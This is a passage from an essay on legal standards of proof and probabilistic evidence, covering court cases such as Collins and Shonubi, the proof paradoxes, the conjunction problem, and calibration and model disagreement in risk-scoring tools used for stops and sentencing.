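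Weinstein said that a standard of 80% means accepting four mistakes against the government to avoid one against the defendant. This confuses a ratio of costs with a ratio of errors, a mistake DeKay identified. But Weinstein was right that a standard of 100%, which 106 judges had told researchers they required, would acquit everyone. He also estimated that the exact figure mattered in at most one criminal case in ten, because in the rest the evidence was either very strong or clearly too weak.

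Weinstein returned to the subject in *United States v. Copeland* (2005), where he had to decide whether a man had shown a "reasonable probability" that he would have avoided deportation but for a legal error. He thought a percentage would make judges' decisions more uniform, but conceded that the choice of percentage was "somewhat arbitrary".

One appeal court has used the survey figures to overturn a finding of guilt. In *In re As.H.* (2004), a woman robbed at night in Washington identified a boy from photographs about a month later. She rated her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten, and there was no other evidence against him. The D.C. Court of Appeals held 2–1 that this could not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Citing Simon and Mahan, the majority said that very few judges, if any, would accept an 80% probability, and all would reject 70%.

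The survey supports neither statement. Of the 347 judges who answered, 108 (31%) gave a figure of eight out of ten or lower, and 27 (8%) gave seven or lower. The court's majority also treated the woman's confidence as the probability that she was right. Nobody had checked how often witnesses who say "eight" pick the right person, so her number was uncalibrated. The court had other reasons for doubting the identification, and the reversal may well have been correct. In dissent, Judge Michael Farrell called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

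### Why most courts refuse

A Nevada trial judge tried to help a jury by placing the standards of proof on a scale from zero to ten. He put probable cause at about one, the civil standard at just over five and reasonable doubt at about "seven and a half". The jury convicted the defendant, but the Supreme Court of Nevada ordered a new trial in *McCullough v. State* (1983). The court called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and said that any attempt to quantify it might lower the prosecution's burden and was likely to confuse jurors.

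His figure of 7.5 certainly lowered the burden in this case, since it is well below the 9 that judges give on average. His figure for probable cause was even further from theirs. These mistakes are reasons to reject his numbers, but a higher number might still be acceptable. An instruction to convict only above 95% would raise the burden for many of the jurors in the surveys. Experiments can test the court's claim about confusion, and Kagehiro and Stanton's students followed numerical instructions better than verbal ones.

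Richard Posner, a Seventh Circuit judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, doubted that probability estimates would help a jury, though he accepted that they help in investment, gambling and scientific research. In a separate opinion in *United States v. Hall* (1988), a cocaine conspiracy case, he wrote that telling jurors to set aside unreasonable doubts is quite different from asking them whether the probability of guilt exceeds 75, 95 or 99%. Unlike gamblers and investors, who learn from results, a juror who puts guilt at 93% never finds out how often such estimates are right.

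In *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, Jon Newman, a federal appeal judge, reviewed the traditional ratios of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted. They range from five to one, which John Adams used in 1770 when he defended British soldiers after the Boston Massacre, to ninety-nine to one. Newman remarked that no one suggests putting such ratios in a jury instruction. A year later, Pi and colleagues proposed telling jurors a percentage derived from them. They argue that giving jurors no number is unfair, since one defendant may go to prison and another go free on identical evidence only because their juries understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" differently.

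The U.S. Supreme Court assesses probable cause mainly by context. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police obtained a warrant after an anonymous letter accused a married couple of dealing drugs and officers confirmed parts of the story. The Court told judges to consider all the circumstances together and ask whether there was a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. It doubted that setting a precise number for the required certainty would help. In *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), the Court described reasonable suspicion and probable cause as "fluid concepts" whose content depends on the setting. It later rejected a fixed checklist for proving the reliability of drug-detection dogs for much the same reason.

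The Court most firmly refused to quantify a standard in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), where an officer had found cocaine in a car and arrested all three men in it. The justices said that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". If exactly one of the men owned the drugs and nothing pointed to which, each had a one-in-three chance of being the owner. The Court thought it reasonable to infer that the men were acting together, which would raise the chance for each of them. But it unanimously upheld an arrest that a strict 50% threshold would have put in doubt, and the surveyed judges place probable cause at about 50%.

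English judges have raised the more basic objection that a past event either happened or did not, so it makes no sense to speak of a 25% chance that it happened. Lord Justice Toulson gave this reason in *Nulty v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a case about a fire at a recycling centre. The trial judge had considered two unlikely explanations and found that a cigarette end dropped by an electrical engineer was a more likely cause than a fault in a cable. The Court of Appeal upheld his finding but rejected the idea that a court decides such questions by assigning percentages. Toulson said a judge must instead ask whether the case for believing that the event happened is stronger than the case for not believing it. The most likely of the explanations offered can therefore still fail if the judge is not persuaded that it is true.

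Proponents of legal probabilism reply that the percentage describes how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a degree of belief can lie between 0 and 1 even when the event is settled. A doctor who has not seen the test results can sensibly say that a patient has a 25% chance of having a broken wrist, although the wrist is either broken or not. Toulson's warning about the most likely explanation holds whether or not one accepts probabilities for past events. If three explanations have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first is the most likely but is still more likely false than true.

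### The couple in the yellow car

Courts distrust numbers in large part because of *People v. Collins* (1968). Janet and Malcolm Collins were tried for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. Witnesses had described a white woman with a blond ponytail and a black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The Collinses matched this description. The prosecutor called a college mathematics teacher and asked him to assume the following frequencies.

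| Feature | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| White woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yellow convertible | 1 in 10 |

The witness multiplied them and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, and the Supreme Court of California reversed.

Nobody had measured the frequencies. Multiplying them was also wrong, because that is valid only for features that occur independently, and men with beards usually have moustaches. If all of them did, that overlap alone would raise the probability to 1 in 3 million. Even if the figure had been correct, jurors who treated it as the probability that the Collinses were innocent would have committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

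To show the size of this last error, the California court supposed that 12 million couples might have been in the area and accepted the 1 in 12 million chance that any one couple would fit the description. Given that one couple fits, the chance that at least one other does too is about 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Bayes' theorem. If the other evidence gave the Collinses a 1 in 6 million chance of being the robbers, the match raises it to about two in three, which is below even the lowest averages that most surveys give for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

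### Tribe and his critics

Two years after the California decision, Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed a sounder way to use such evidence. An expert would show jurors how to use Bayes' theorem to combine a statistic with their view of the rest of the case. In their example, police find a woman's body and a knife with a palm print that one person in a thousand would match. The print matches her boyfriend, who had quarrelled with her the night before. A juror who thought him 25% likely to be guilty before hearing about the print would have prior odds of 1 to 3. The match multiplies those odds by 1,000, which raises the probability of guilt to 99.7%.

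Tribe wrote *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) largely to oppose this plan. He objected that jurors would have to put a number on the defendant's guilt partway through the trial, which fits badly with presuming him innocent. He also expected the figure for the print to crowd out evidence that nobody can measure, such as whether the boyfriend's account sounded honest. The print shows at most who touched the knife, and an innocent man could have handled it earlier or been framed. Jurors given only the printed table would not see that, if an innocent defendant had a 10% chance of matching in such a way, the likelihood ratio would drop from 1,000 to about 10 and the probability of guilt from 99.7% to about 77%.

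Tribe's remaining objection applies to any numerical standard, however well calculated. Every criminal justice system convicts some innocent people, but each jury can still try to avoid doing so. A jury told to convict at a 95% probability of guilt has official permission to convict someone it thinks has a one-in-twenty chance of being innocent. Tribe thought that giving this permission openly would damage the respect for the accused that a trial is supposed to express.

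Finkelstein and Fairley replied to Tribe in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. They argued that jurors must give a statistic some weight with or without an expert's help, so the theorem has to be compared with unaided intuition, which also goes wrong. This answers Tribe's worry about measurable evidence crowding out the rest well, since the jurors in the Collins case were overwhelmed without the theorem, but it does not address his point about openly accepting doubt.

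In 2005, Harry Saunders argued that a vague standard of proof violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because juries that hear the same facts can reach opposite verdicts merely by reading the standard differently. He gave 130 business professionals some training in probability and asked them what probability of guilt proof beyond reasonable doubt required. Their answers ranged from 50% to 99.9%. If jurors vary as widely, some defendants already face jurors who would convict on an even chance of guilt, and the defendants are not told. Stating a number would remove one source of difference between jurors, though some would still be better than others at judging evidence.

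### Which objections reach a machine

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, draws a lesson for developers from the Nevada case. She argues that they should count an AI system's mistakes and also study whether they are ones a reasonable person might make, and that no formula can settle in advance what is reasonable in every setting. This is sensible advice for evaluating a system, but a system that flags people needs a threshold for its score unless the developer shows the score to an official and lets the official decide.

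Software applies 0.91 exactly as written, so the worry about confusing jurors mostly disappears, but numbers could still confuse the people who read the output. An officer who sees "0.60" next to a name may take it for the probability of guilt when it measures something else, much as the judges in Washington treated a witness's confidence as the chance that she was right.

Posner's point that jurors lack practice with probabilities doesn't apply to a machine, provided that someone records outcomes. Some classifiers, by design, multiply the weights of several features as if they were independent, as the mathematics teacher did in Collins, and their scores come out too extreme. A developer can find the error by checking how many of the cases scored at 0.99 were really positive, but nobody could check the Collins figure of 1 in 12 million this way. The same check answers Toulson's objection,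 because calibration is measured over many cases and doesn't require any single past event to be partly true. It is much harder to run on verdicts, because the truth often stays unknown.

A threshold of 0.45 is a policy choice, like a speed limit, and doesn't have to be the only correct definition of probable cause. False precision is still a problem in the scores, which are estimates. A system that flags a man at 0.46 and ignores another at 0.44 may be acting on a difference that its data cannot support.

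Lowering the burden is more dangerous in software than in an instruction. McCullough's lawyers could read the transcript and appeal, but if a company sets a threshold at 0.75 and keeps it a trade secret, the defendant may never learn of it. The mistake also affects everyone the system scores.

The Supreme Court's reliance on context applies fully to machines. Kaplan's formula can account for some of that context, such as the difference in stakes between a search for a stolen bicycle and a search for a bomb, but it cannot supply facts the system never received. A judge following *Gates* must consider everything the police knew, including the innocent explanation a suspect gave at the roadside, which a score built from age, record and location leaves out. An official can consider the missing facts only if the score is one part of the evidence and crossing the threshold does not decide the matter.

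Tribe's objection to accepting error openly is strongest for convictions, where each jury is supposed to aim to make no mistakes. It is much weaker for stops and arrests, because the law already openly allows police to act against people who are probably innocent. Courts have also put a number on preponderance of the evidence despite the objection.

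## Is a high enough probability proof?

Even if a legislature settled every dispute about numbers, one could still object that a high probability is not the same as proof. Philosophers support this objection with imaginary cases called the proof paradoxes, in which the probability of guilt or liability passes the threshold but a verdict against the defendant still seems wrong.

### Gatecrashers, prisoners and a bus

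In 1977 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, which is enough on a balance of probabilities. The same evidence would succeed against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect from all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

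Charles Nesson, an American law professor, gave a criminal version in 1979. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. One prisoner takes no part, but there is no evidence of which one. Each prisoner is therefore 99% likely to be guilty, which is above most figures proposed for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Most people would still refuse to convict on that basis.

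In Tribe's example of a civil case, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman and nobody else sees the accident. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and the Red Bus company owns the rest, so the bus was 80% likely to be Blue's. Few people think she should win on this evidence alone.

The bus example has a real counterpart in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop at about one in the morning when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable showed a bus setting off toward her at 12:45 on a thirty-minute trip. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the higher court agreed, reasoning that a private or chartered bus could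 have used the street. The court held that the evidence had to produce "actual belief" in her claim, and that it was not enough that the "mathematical chances somewhat favor" it.

This decision is weaker support for the paradox than philosophers tend to assume. Nobody had counted the buses, and the judges wrote only that the chances "perhaps" favoured her, so they may have found the evidence weak. American courts have also been inconsistent. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, mentions a 1980 case in which a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. He warns that this evidence may not have been purely statistical.

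The cases are puzzling because courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares a witness who says the bus was Blue's, and who is right 70% of the time, with Blue's 70% market share. The chance of a mistaken verdict is 30% either way, but courts will usually act on the witness and not on the market share.

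### Does the evidence depend on what happened?

Enoch and colleagues find the same pattern in lotteries. Someone holding a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know, before seeing the result, that he has lost. Someone whose ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance does seem to know he has lost once he reads different winning numbers in the newspaper, even if the possibility of a misprint leaves him the same one-in-a-million chance of having won.

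They explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person most probably would not hold it if it were false. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the paper would most probably have printed its numbers. The man who relies on the odds would believe he had lost even if he had won. Likewise, if a red bus had hit the woman, Blue would still own 80% of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still blame Blue, but a witness would probably have reported a red bus.

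Enoch and colleagues distrust statistics because they think the law should reward people for obeying it, not because they think it should value sensitivity for its own sake. If the rodeo's organisers can win on attendance figures alone, a spectator gains nothing by paying, because the evidence against him is the same either way. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), doubts that such cases are common enough to change anyone's behaviour.

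A more basic difficulty is that no false verdict can be sensitive. Suppose several honest witnesses are all mistaken and a careful jury convicts an innocent man. The jury behaved reasonably, but its belief fails the test because it is false. Defenders can reply that the test should apply to the kind of evidence rather than the single verdict, but they would then have to say how reliably that kind of evidence must track the truth.

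In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2025), the evidence scholar Michael Pardo objects that good evidence can be insensitive. He imagines a witness whom only an elaborate disguise could have fooled. If the accused were innocent, she would still have identified him, because someone else would have been disguised as him. Her testimony is still strong because such a disguise is so far-fetched. Pardo prefers to ask whether the evidence could easily have been wrong, a test that philosophers call safety.

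Martin Smith proposes a different test, normic support, which a false verdict can still pass. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim being false would require a special explanation. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one. If Joe turns out to be the customer who paid, that requires no special explanation, because one of the 100 had to be. But if a witness swears that she saw Joe steal a television and he is innocent, her false testimony does require one. Perhaps she lied or mistook him for someone else.

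But what needs explaining depends on who is asking. Ross points out that a psychologist who knows how often witnesses err under stress may not be surprised by another mistake. The test also looks too strict when applied to DNA evidence. In a cold hit, the police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, and there may be almost no other evidence against him. Smith holds that a cold hit lacks normic support, since a coincidental match would need no special explanation. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if Smith is right, virtually no other trial evidence has normic support either. The test would then exclude fingerprints along with market shares, so it would not explain why courts treat them differently.

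Other philosophers require knowledge. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did, because otherwise even a correct verdict is correct only by luck. A witness says "blue" because a blue bus went past her, but the accident had no effect on Blue's market share. On Sarah Moss's account, the court in a civil case must know that the defendant is probably liable, and in a criminal case it must know that he is guilty or at least extremely likely to be. A court can know that someone is probably liable even if he turns out not to be, so Moss's civil standard allows for honest mistakes.

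Pardo replies that American courts regularly treat facts as proved without such knowledge. Moss's standard would also tilt civil cases against the plaintiff, who could lose with the better case because the court did not know that her claim was more than 50% likely. For criminal trials, *Norms of criminal conviction* argues that a juror can properly vote to convict even if the verdict is false, and even if she does not believe the defendant is guilty. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Fisher and Spectre warn against "knowledge-fetishism". They think the law should serve moral and political ends, and that knowledge matters only as far as it helps achieve them.

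### Comparing explanations

Pardo and Ronald Allen, another American evidence scholar, deny that the civil standard is a 50% threshold. Under their theory, called relative plausibility, a court compares the two sides' explanations. A plaintiff needs the better explanation, but that isn't enough for a prosecutor, because a plausible innocent explanation can still raise a reasonable doubt.

The paradoxes are then what Pardo calls "merely unspecified cases", with too little information for a decision. That is a fair answer to the bus example, since a real plaintiff could look for repair records or question the drivers. It works less well for the prison yard, where Nesson stipulated that there is nothing more to find. But the theory can explain an acquittal there, because any of the hundred prisoners could plausibly claim to be the one who stood aside.

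Critics complain that the theory leaves the relation between plausibility and probability unclear. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, answers that the two sides are not rivals, because they address different questions. Relative plausibility describes the task, which is to compare explanations and decide whether one is sufficiently better. Probability theory describes a way of carrying it out. Lazic compares this to the difference between saying that a computer sorts numbers and naming the procedure it uses. He relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that any numerical scale of plausibility obeying certain rules of consistency behaves like probability. If H_P is the prosecution's explanation, H_D the defence's and E the evidence, the relative plausibility of the two is

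P(H_P | E) / P(H_D | E),

which is the posterior odds of one explanation against the other.

Lazic argues persuasively that a consistent comparison of explanations can use probabilities, but his equation does not solve the paradoxes. The odds that a given prisoner joined the attack are 99 to 1, and the odds that a given spectator did not pay are 501 to 499. If relative plausibility is just posterior odds, both cases pass their thresholds again, and Allen and Pardo lose their reason for calling them undecidable. They could reply that plausibility includes something the odds leave out, but that would reopen the dispute.

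Edward Cheng, an American law professor, also thinks courts should compare rival accounts, but he uses probability theory to do it. He argued in 2012 that a plaintiff should win if her account is more probable than the defendant's, even if its own probability is below 50%. On this approach, the answer to the paradoxes depends on the likelihood ratio. Blue's market share is 80% whichever company's bus hit the woman, so the figure is equally likely under both accounts. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it doesn't favor either account.

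The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Christian Dahlman, who finds that the ratio is well above 1 under plausible assumptions. To see how this can happen, suppose the court knows that one company owns 80% of the buses, but not which one. If a Blue bus caused the accident, there is an 80% chance that Blue is the larger company. If a Red bus did, the chance is 20%. Learning that Blue is the larger company therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that Blue was responsible from 50% to 80%. Cheng's argument thus depends on assuming that the court knew the market share from the start but gave it no weight in the prior odds.

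### The conjunction problem

Cohen raised another difficulty for thresholds, which also arises when the evidence is not statistical. A plaintiff usually has to prove several elements, and courts ask whether she has proved each one. Suppose the injured woman must prove that the bus was Blue's and that its driver was careless. The two elements are independent, and each has a probability of 0.7.

| Whose bus | Driver | Probability |
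|---|---|---|
| Blue's | Careless | 0.49 |
| Blue's | Careful | 0.21 |
| Another company's | Careless | 0.21 |
| Another company's | Careful | 0.09 |

She has proved each element on the balance of probabilities and should win. But Blue is liable only in the first row, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so her whole claim is more likely false than true. The same problem arises in criminal trials, where the prosecution must usually prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the probability of guilt is about 90%, just below the threshold of 0.91 derived from Blackstone's ratio.

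The woman wins under Cheng's method because 0.49 is larger than each of the other three figures. Rafal Urbaniak, a Polish philosopher, objects that this splits the defence into three parts. Blue needs to say only that at least one element is false, and the probability of that is 0.51.

Lazic multiplies the odds on the two elements, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets 5.4 in the woman's favour. But 5.4 is 0.49/0.09, which compares only the first and last rows of the table. It leaves out the two middle rows, which have a combined probability of 0.42. Blue is not liable in those rows either, so the odds on the whole claim are 0.49 to 0.51, slightly against her.

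The British statistician Philip Dawid suggested measuring the strength of evidence by likelihood ratios, since several independent testimonies together can give stronger support than any one of them. Urbaniak showed, however, that the likelihood ratio for the combined claim can be lower than the ratio for each element.

Lazic's other reply is better. He says that the law requires only that each element meet the standard, so nobody needs the joint probability, and that requiring proof element by element is a policy choice. But under Kaplan's rule the harm comes from a wrong verdict, and a verdict against Blue is wrong if either element is false, so the threshold should apply to the claim as a whole. A probabilist who accepts Kaplan's reasoning should therefore admit that the woman narrowly loses.

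Some probabilists recommend assessing the whole claim against all the evidence, which removes the need to assume that its elements are independent. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. For example, if careless driving is 80% likely given that the bus was Blue's, the joint probability is 0.56 and the woman wins. A tool that scores each element separately does not provide the joint probability.

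### What probabilists reply

Some probabilists accept the verdicts that seem wrong. They regard the preference for witnesses over statistics as a bias, since witnesses are often unreliable and statistics could make courts more accurate. In 100 accidents like the one in Tribe's example, a court that always found against Blue would be right about 80 times, while one that never did would be right about 20 times. But the more accurate court would make Blue pay for all 100 accidents and Red for none, so Red would have little reason to train its drivers.

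Other probabilists deny that the probability is so high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the legal scholar David Kaye that a court may find it suspicious that a plaintiff has no evidence except a market share, and may lower the probability below 50%. Dale Nance similarly argues that a defendant should not lose when expected evidence is missing, a point about what philosophers call the weight of evidence. These replies work for the bus example but not for the prison yard, where the lack of evidence is nobody's fault.

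Courts have also convicted people on little more than a cold hit. A Missouri appeal court held in 2008 that a DNA match can be enough for a guilty verdict if the amount, type and location of the material rule out casual contact and the chance that someone else was the source is one in a quintillion. Describing the figure as the chance that someone else was the source is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, but the mistake hardly matters when the figure is this small.

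It matters a great deal when the profile is more common. Suppose that one person in 100 million has the profile, and that 10 million people could have left the trace. The prior odds are about 1 to 10 million, the match multiplies them by 100 million, and the posterior odds are 10 to 1. The defendant is then about 91% likely to be the source, before accounting for laboratory errors or close relatives. If one person in 10 million has the profile, that probability falls to about 50%.

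Ross changes the bus example to show that purely statistical evidence can be convincing. Blue runs 75% of the buses on the route and Red runs 25%. The bus left marks from a brand of tyre found on 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's. It also lost a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's. The likelihood ratios are 18 and 48, so if the two features are independent within each fleet, the odds that the bus was Blue's rise from 3 to 1 to about 2,600 to 1. Most people would now hold Blue liable, although all the evidence is statistical.

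Cold hits and hubcaps are good evidence that statistics can sometimes prove a case, but weaker evidence that probability alone is enough. The tyre marks, the hubcap and the DNA are all traces of the event, and they would probably have been different if someone else had been responsible. They therefore do well on the sensitivity test, which the market share fails. This is a reason to prefer sensitivity to normic support, at least as an account of what courts do.

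Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. Workers who fell ill after handling asbestos for several negligent employers could not show whose fibres had caused the disease. British courts let them recover compensation based on estimates of exposure and risk. Ross approves because all the employers were at fault and the workers would otherwise have received nothing. His argument is about who should bear a loss, so it does not support convicting a prisoner who may have done nothing wrong.

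### A perfectly calibrated 0.95

A model that gave every man in Nesson's prison yard a score of 0.99 would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate between the guilty and the innocent. The checkpoint model that gave everyone the base rate had the same problem. The paradox is partly a warning against relying on scores that are calibrated but do not discriminate.

Two imaginary tools illustrate this with a score of 0.95. Looters stole 95 of the 100 televisions that people carried out of a shop during a riot, and Tool A gives everyone caught with one a score of 0.95. Tool B analyses camera footage from another shop, where half of the people who carried out televisions had paid. It gives 0.95 to those who appear to walk past the tills, and 95% of them are thieves. Both tools are perfectly calibrated, but Tool A's output has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is the same for thieves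 and customers, while Tool B's has a likelihood ratio of 19.

| Position | Tool A's 0.95 | Tool B's 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold of 0.91 | Enough to convict | Enough to convict |
| Sensitivity | Fails, because a paying customer would get the same score | Passes, because a paying customer would probably get a lower score |
| Normic support | Fails | Fails as a bare number, though the footage itself might pass |
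| Knowledge | Fails | Could pass if the footage gives the court knowledge of guilt |
| Relative plausibility | Offers no account of what this person did | Supports the prosecution's account, but a plausible innocent one still raises a doubt |
| Cheng's comparison | Adds nothing | Counts in favour of guilt |

The two scores count the same only if proof is purely a matter of passing a probability threshold. Under every other position, a court would need to know what produced the score, which calibration tests cannot show. Even a probabilist might hesitate to rely on Tool A if the police could have checked the footage but did not.

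### Stops and arrests

The objection is much weaker for decisions that do not declare anyone guilty. Martin Smith accepts that one might justifiably believe Joe is very likely a thief, and denies only that one may conclude Joe is a thief. Probable cause does not require that conclusion, and in *Maryland v. Pringle* the police could lawfully arrest all three men in the car. Similarly, few people would object if the police held all 100 prisoners for questioning. An arrest is provisional, and the investigation that follows may clear the innocent prisoner.

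The problem with purely statistical evidence remains before trial, however. Smith thinks that even prosecuting Joe on the statistic alone would seriously wrong him. Enoch and colleagues also extend the problem to findings about future dangerousness, on which courts base some detentions. Their argument about incentives applies to street stops too, whether or not search law requires individualised suspicion. If a score depends only on a man's age and neighbourhood, carrying a weapon does not change it, so stops based on that score give him no reason to leave the weapon at home.

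## What does a calibrated score say about one person?

A calibrated score is the rate of the outcome among all the people who receive it. A second model that uses other facts about a man will put him in a different group, where the outcome may be more or less common. One perfectly calibrated model can therefore give him a low score while another gives him a high one.

### Two scores for one driver

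Suppose police searched 1,000 cars on a motorway and found drugs in 500, a base rate of 50%. Model A's only input is whether the car is rented, and Model B's only input is whether it is night.

| | Night | Day | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | 225 of 250 (90%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Owned | 125 of 250 (50%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All cars | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

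Model A gives rented cars a score of 0.7 and owned cars 0.3. Model B gives cars 0.7 at night and 0.3 by day. Owen is driving his own car at night, so he gets 0.3 from Model A and 0.7 from Model B. If probable cause were a threshold of 0.45, the police could search him under Model B but not under Model A. Tests of overall performance can't determine which model to use, because both are perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.7.

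The rate for owned cars at night is 50%, which differs from both scores and can't be worked out from them. If only 100 of the 1,000 cars had been owned cars at night, both models could have been perfectly calibrated whether the police found drugs in all 100 or in none.

The 50% may not be Owen's own probability either, since another fact about him might split his group again. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, explain why data cannot settle whether it is. In one imaginary world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. The weather records of the two worlds would look alike.

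*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not a problem, because probabilities are predictions made by models. On that view, Owen has no single true probability that the models could get wrong, but the police still have to decide whether to search his car.

### The toll collector

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is unclear which rate should apply to him. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this advice does not help if someone belongs to two equally narrow classes. Owen does, for anyone who has only the two models to go on.

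The problem affected a prison sentence in *United States v. Shonubi*. In December 1991, officers at Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who worked in New Jersey. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on how much he had smuggled in total, and prosecutors said he had made seven earlier trips.

Nobody knew how much Shonubi had carried on his seven earlier trips. The prosecution's expert took the amounts seized from 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the airport. He had a computer draw seven of these amounts at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded that Shonubi was 99% likely to have smuggled at least 2,090.2 grams in total on the seven trips.

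Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson objected in 2001 that Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors presumably smuggle almost no heroin, so why should the court use the figures for smugglers rather than those for toll collectors?

That example has a fairly good answer. James Franklin would define the class by every feature that the data show to be relevant to the outcome, and being a toll collector was not one. Edward Cheng, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), treats choosing a class as choosing between statistical models. A good model fits the data without being so complicated that it also fits the noise. A model based on toll collectors would do worse on this test than one based on drug couriers.

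A second expert suggested that smugglers carry more as they gain experience, in which case the seized amounts would overstate what Shonubi carried on his early trips. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, answered that beginners practise by swallowing grapes and are also more likely to be caught. Nobody could test either theory, because the data did not record how many trips each smuggler had made. Colyvan and Regan later described the reference class problem as uncertainty about which statistical model to use, and this version of their criticism is much stronger. The 99% figure was correct only if the amounts Shonubi carried on his seven trips resembled random draws from the amounts seized from other smugglers, an assumption the simulation could not test.

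Later analyses found that an estimated total above 3,000 grams depended heavily on a few extreme cases. Even when statisticians read the data in Shonubi's favour, the total stayed above 1,000 grams, the threshold that mattered for his sentence. But the Second Circuit ruled in 1997 that the sentence had to rest on the 427.4 grams alone. The court required specific evidence of what Shonubi himself had carried, such as records, admissions or testimony.

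Courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded testimony about a group's risk because it was not "individualized". Slobogin, in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, replies that experts always generalise from other people, for example when they describe the symptoms of schizophrenia or explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes. He would ask whether the people studied resemble the defendant. An instrument tested on seriously mentally ill patients, for instance, should not be used to assess a sex offender who has no such illness. This is a better test than a ban on group evidence, but someone must still choose which group to compare the defendant with. Slobogin concedes that no sufficiently large sample could match a defendant on most of his important features.

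### How often do good models disagree?

Computer scientists call the same problem predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun define it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, measured how much a person's risk estimate can differ between models that fit the data almost equally well. They used arrest data from people scored by COMPAS, an American tool that forecasts reoffending. They found the best-fitting model of a simple kind, then searched, for each person, for a model that fitted almost as well, within a tolerance of 1%, but gave a very different estimate. For 51.4% of the people, at least one such model gave an estimate at least 20 percentage points away from the best-fitting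 model's. The figure was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

Switching to any single competing model would have moved fewer estimates, at most 5.4% of them, by 20 points. An agency thinking of changing its tool might find this lower figure reassuring, but a defendant who asks whether some equally defensible tool would have scored him much lower needs the earlier, higher one.

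The disagreement was milder in a prison system. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to help judge whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and tried them on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of the predictions, even though they often gave the same facts different weights. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the inmates. For each of the others, at least one system predicted reoffending and at least one did not. Most of those inmates had scores close to the threshold.

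The 51% and the 30% are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things, and a person's estimate can move by 20 points without crossing a threshold or cross one by moving a single point. Singh and Castillo also required their systems to lower an inmate's score when he made progress in rehabilitation, which may have kept the predictions closer together. Their 78 systems are only a sample of those possible, so the true share of inmates with conflicting labels could be higher than 30%.

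### Calibration on many groups

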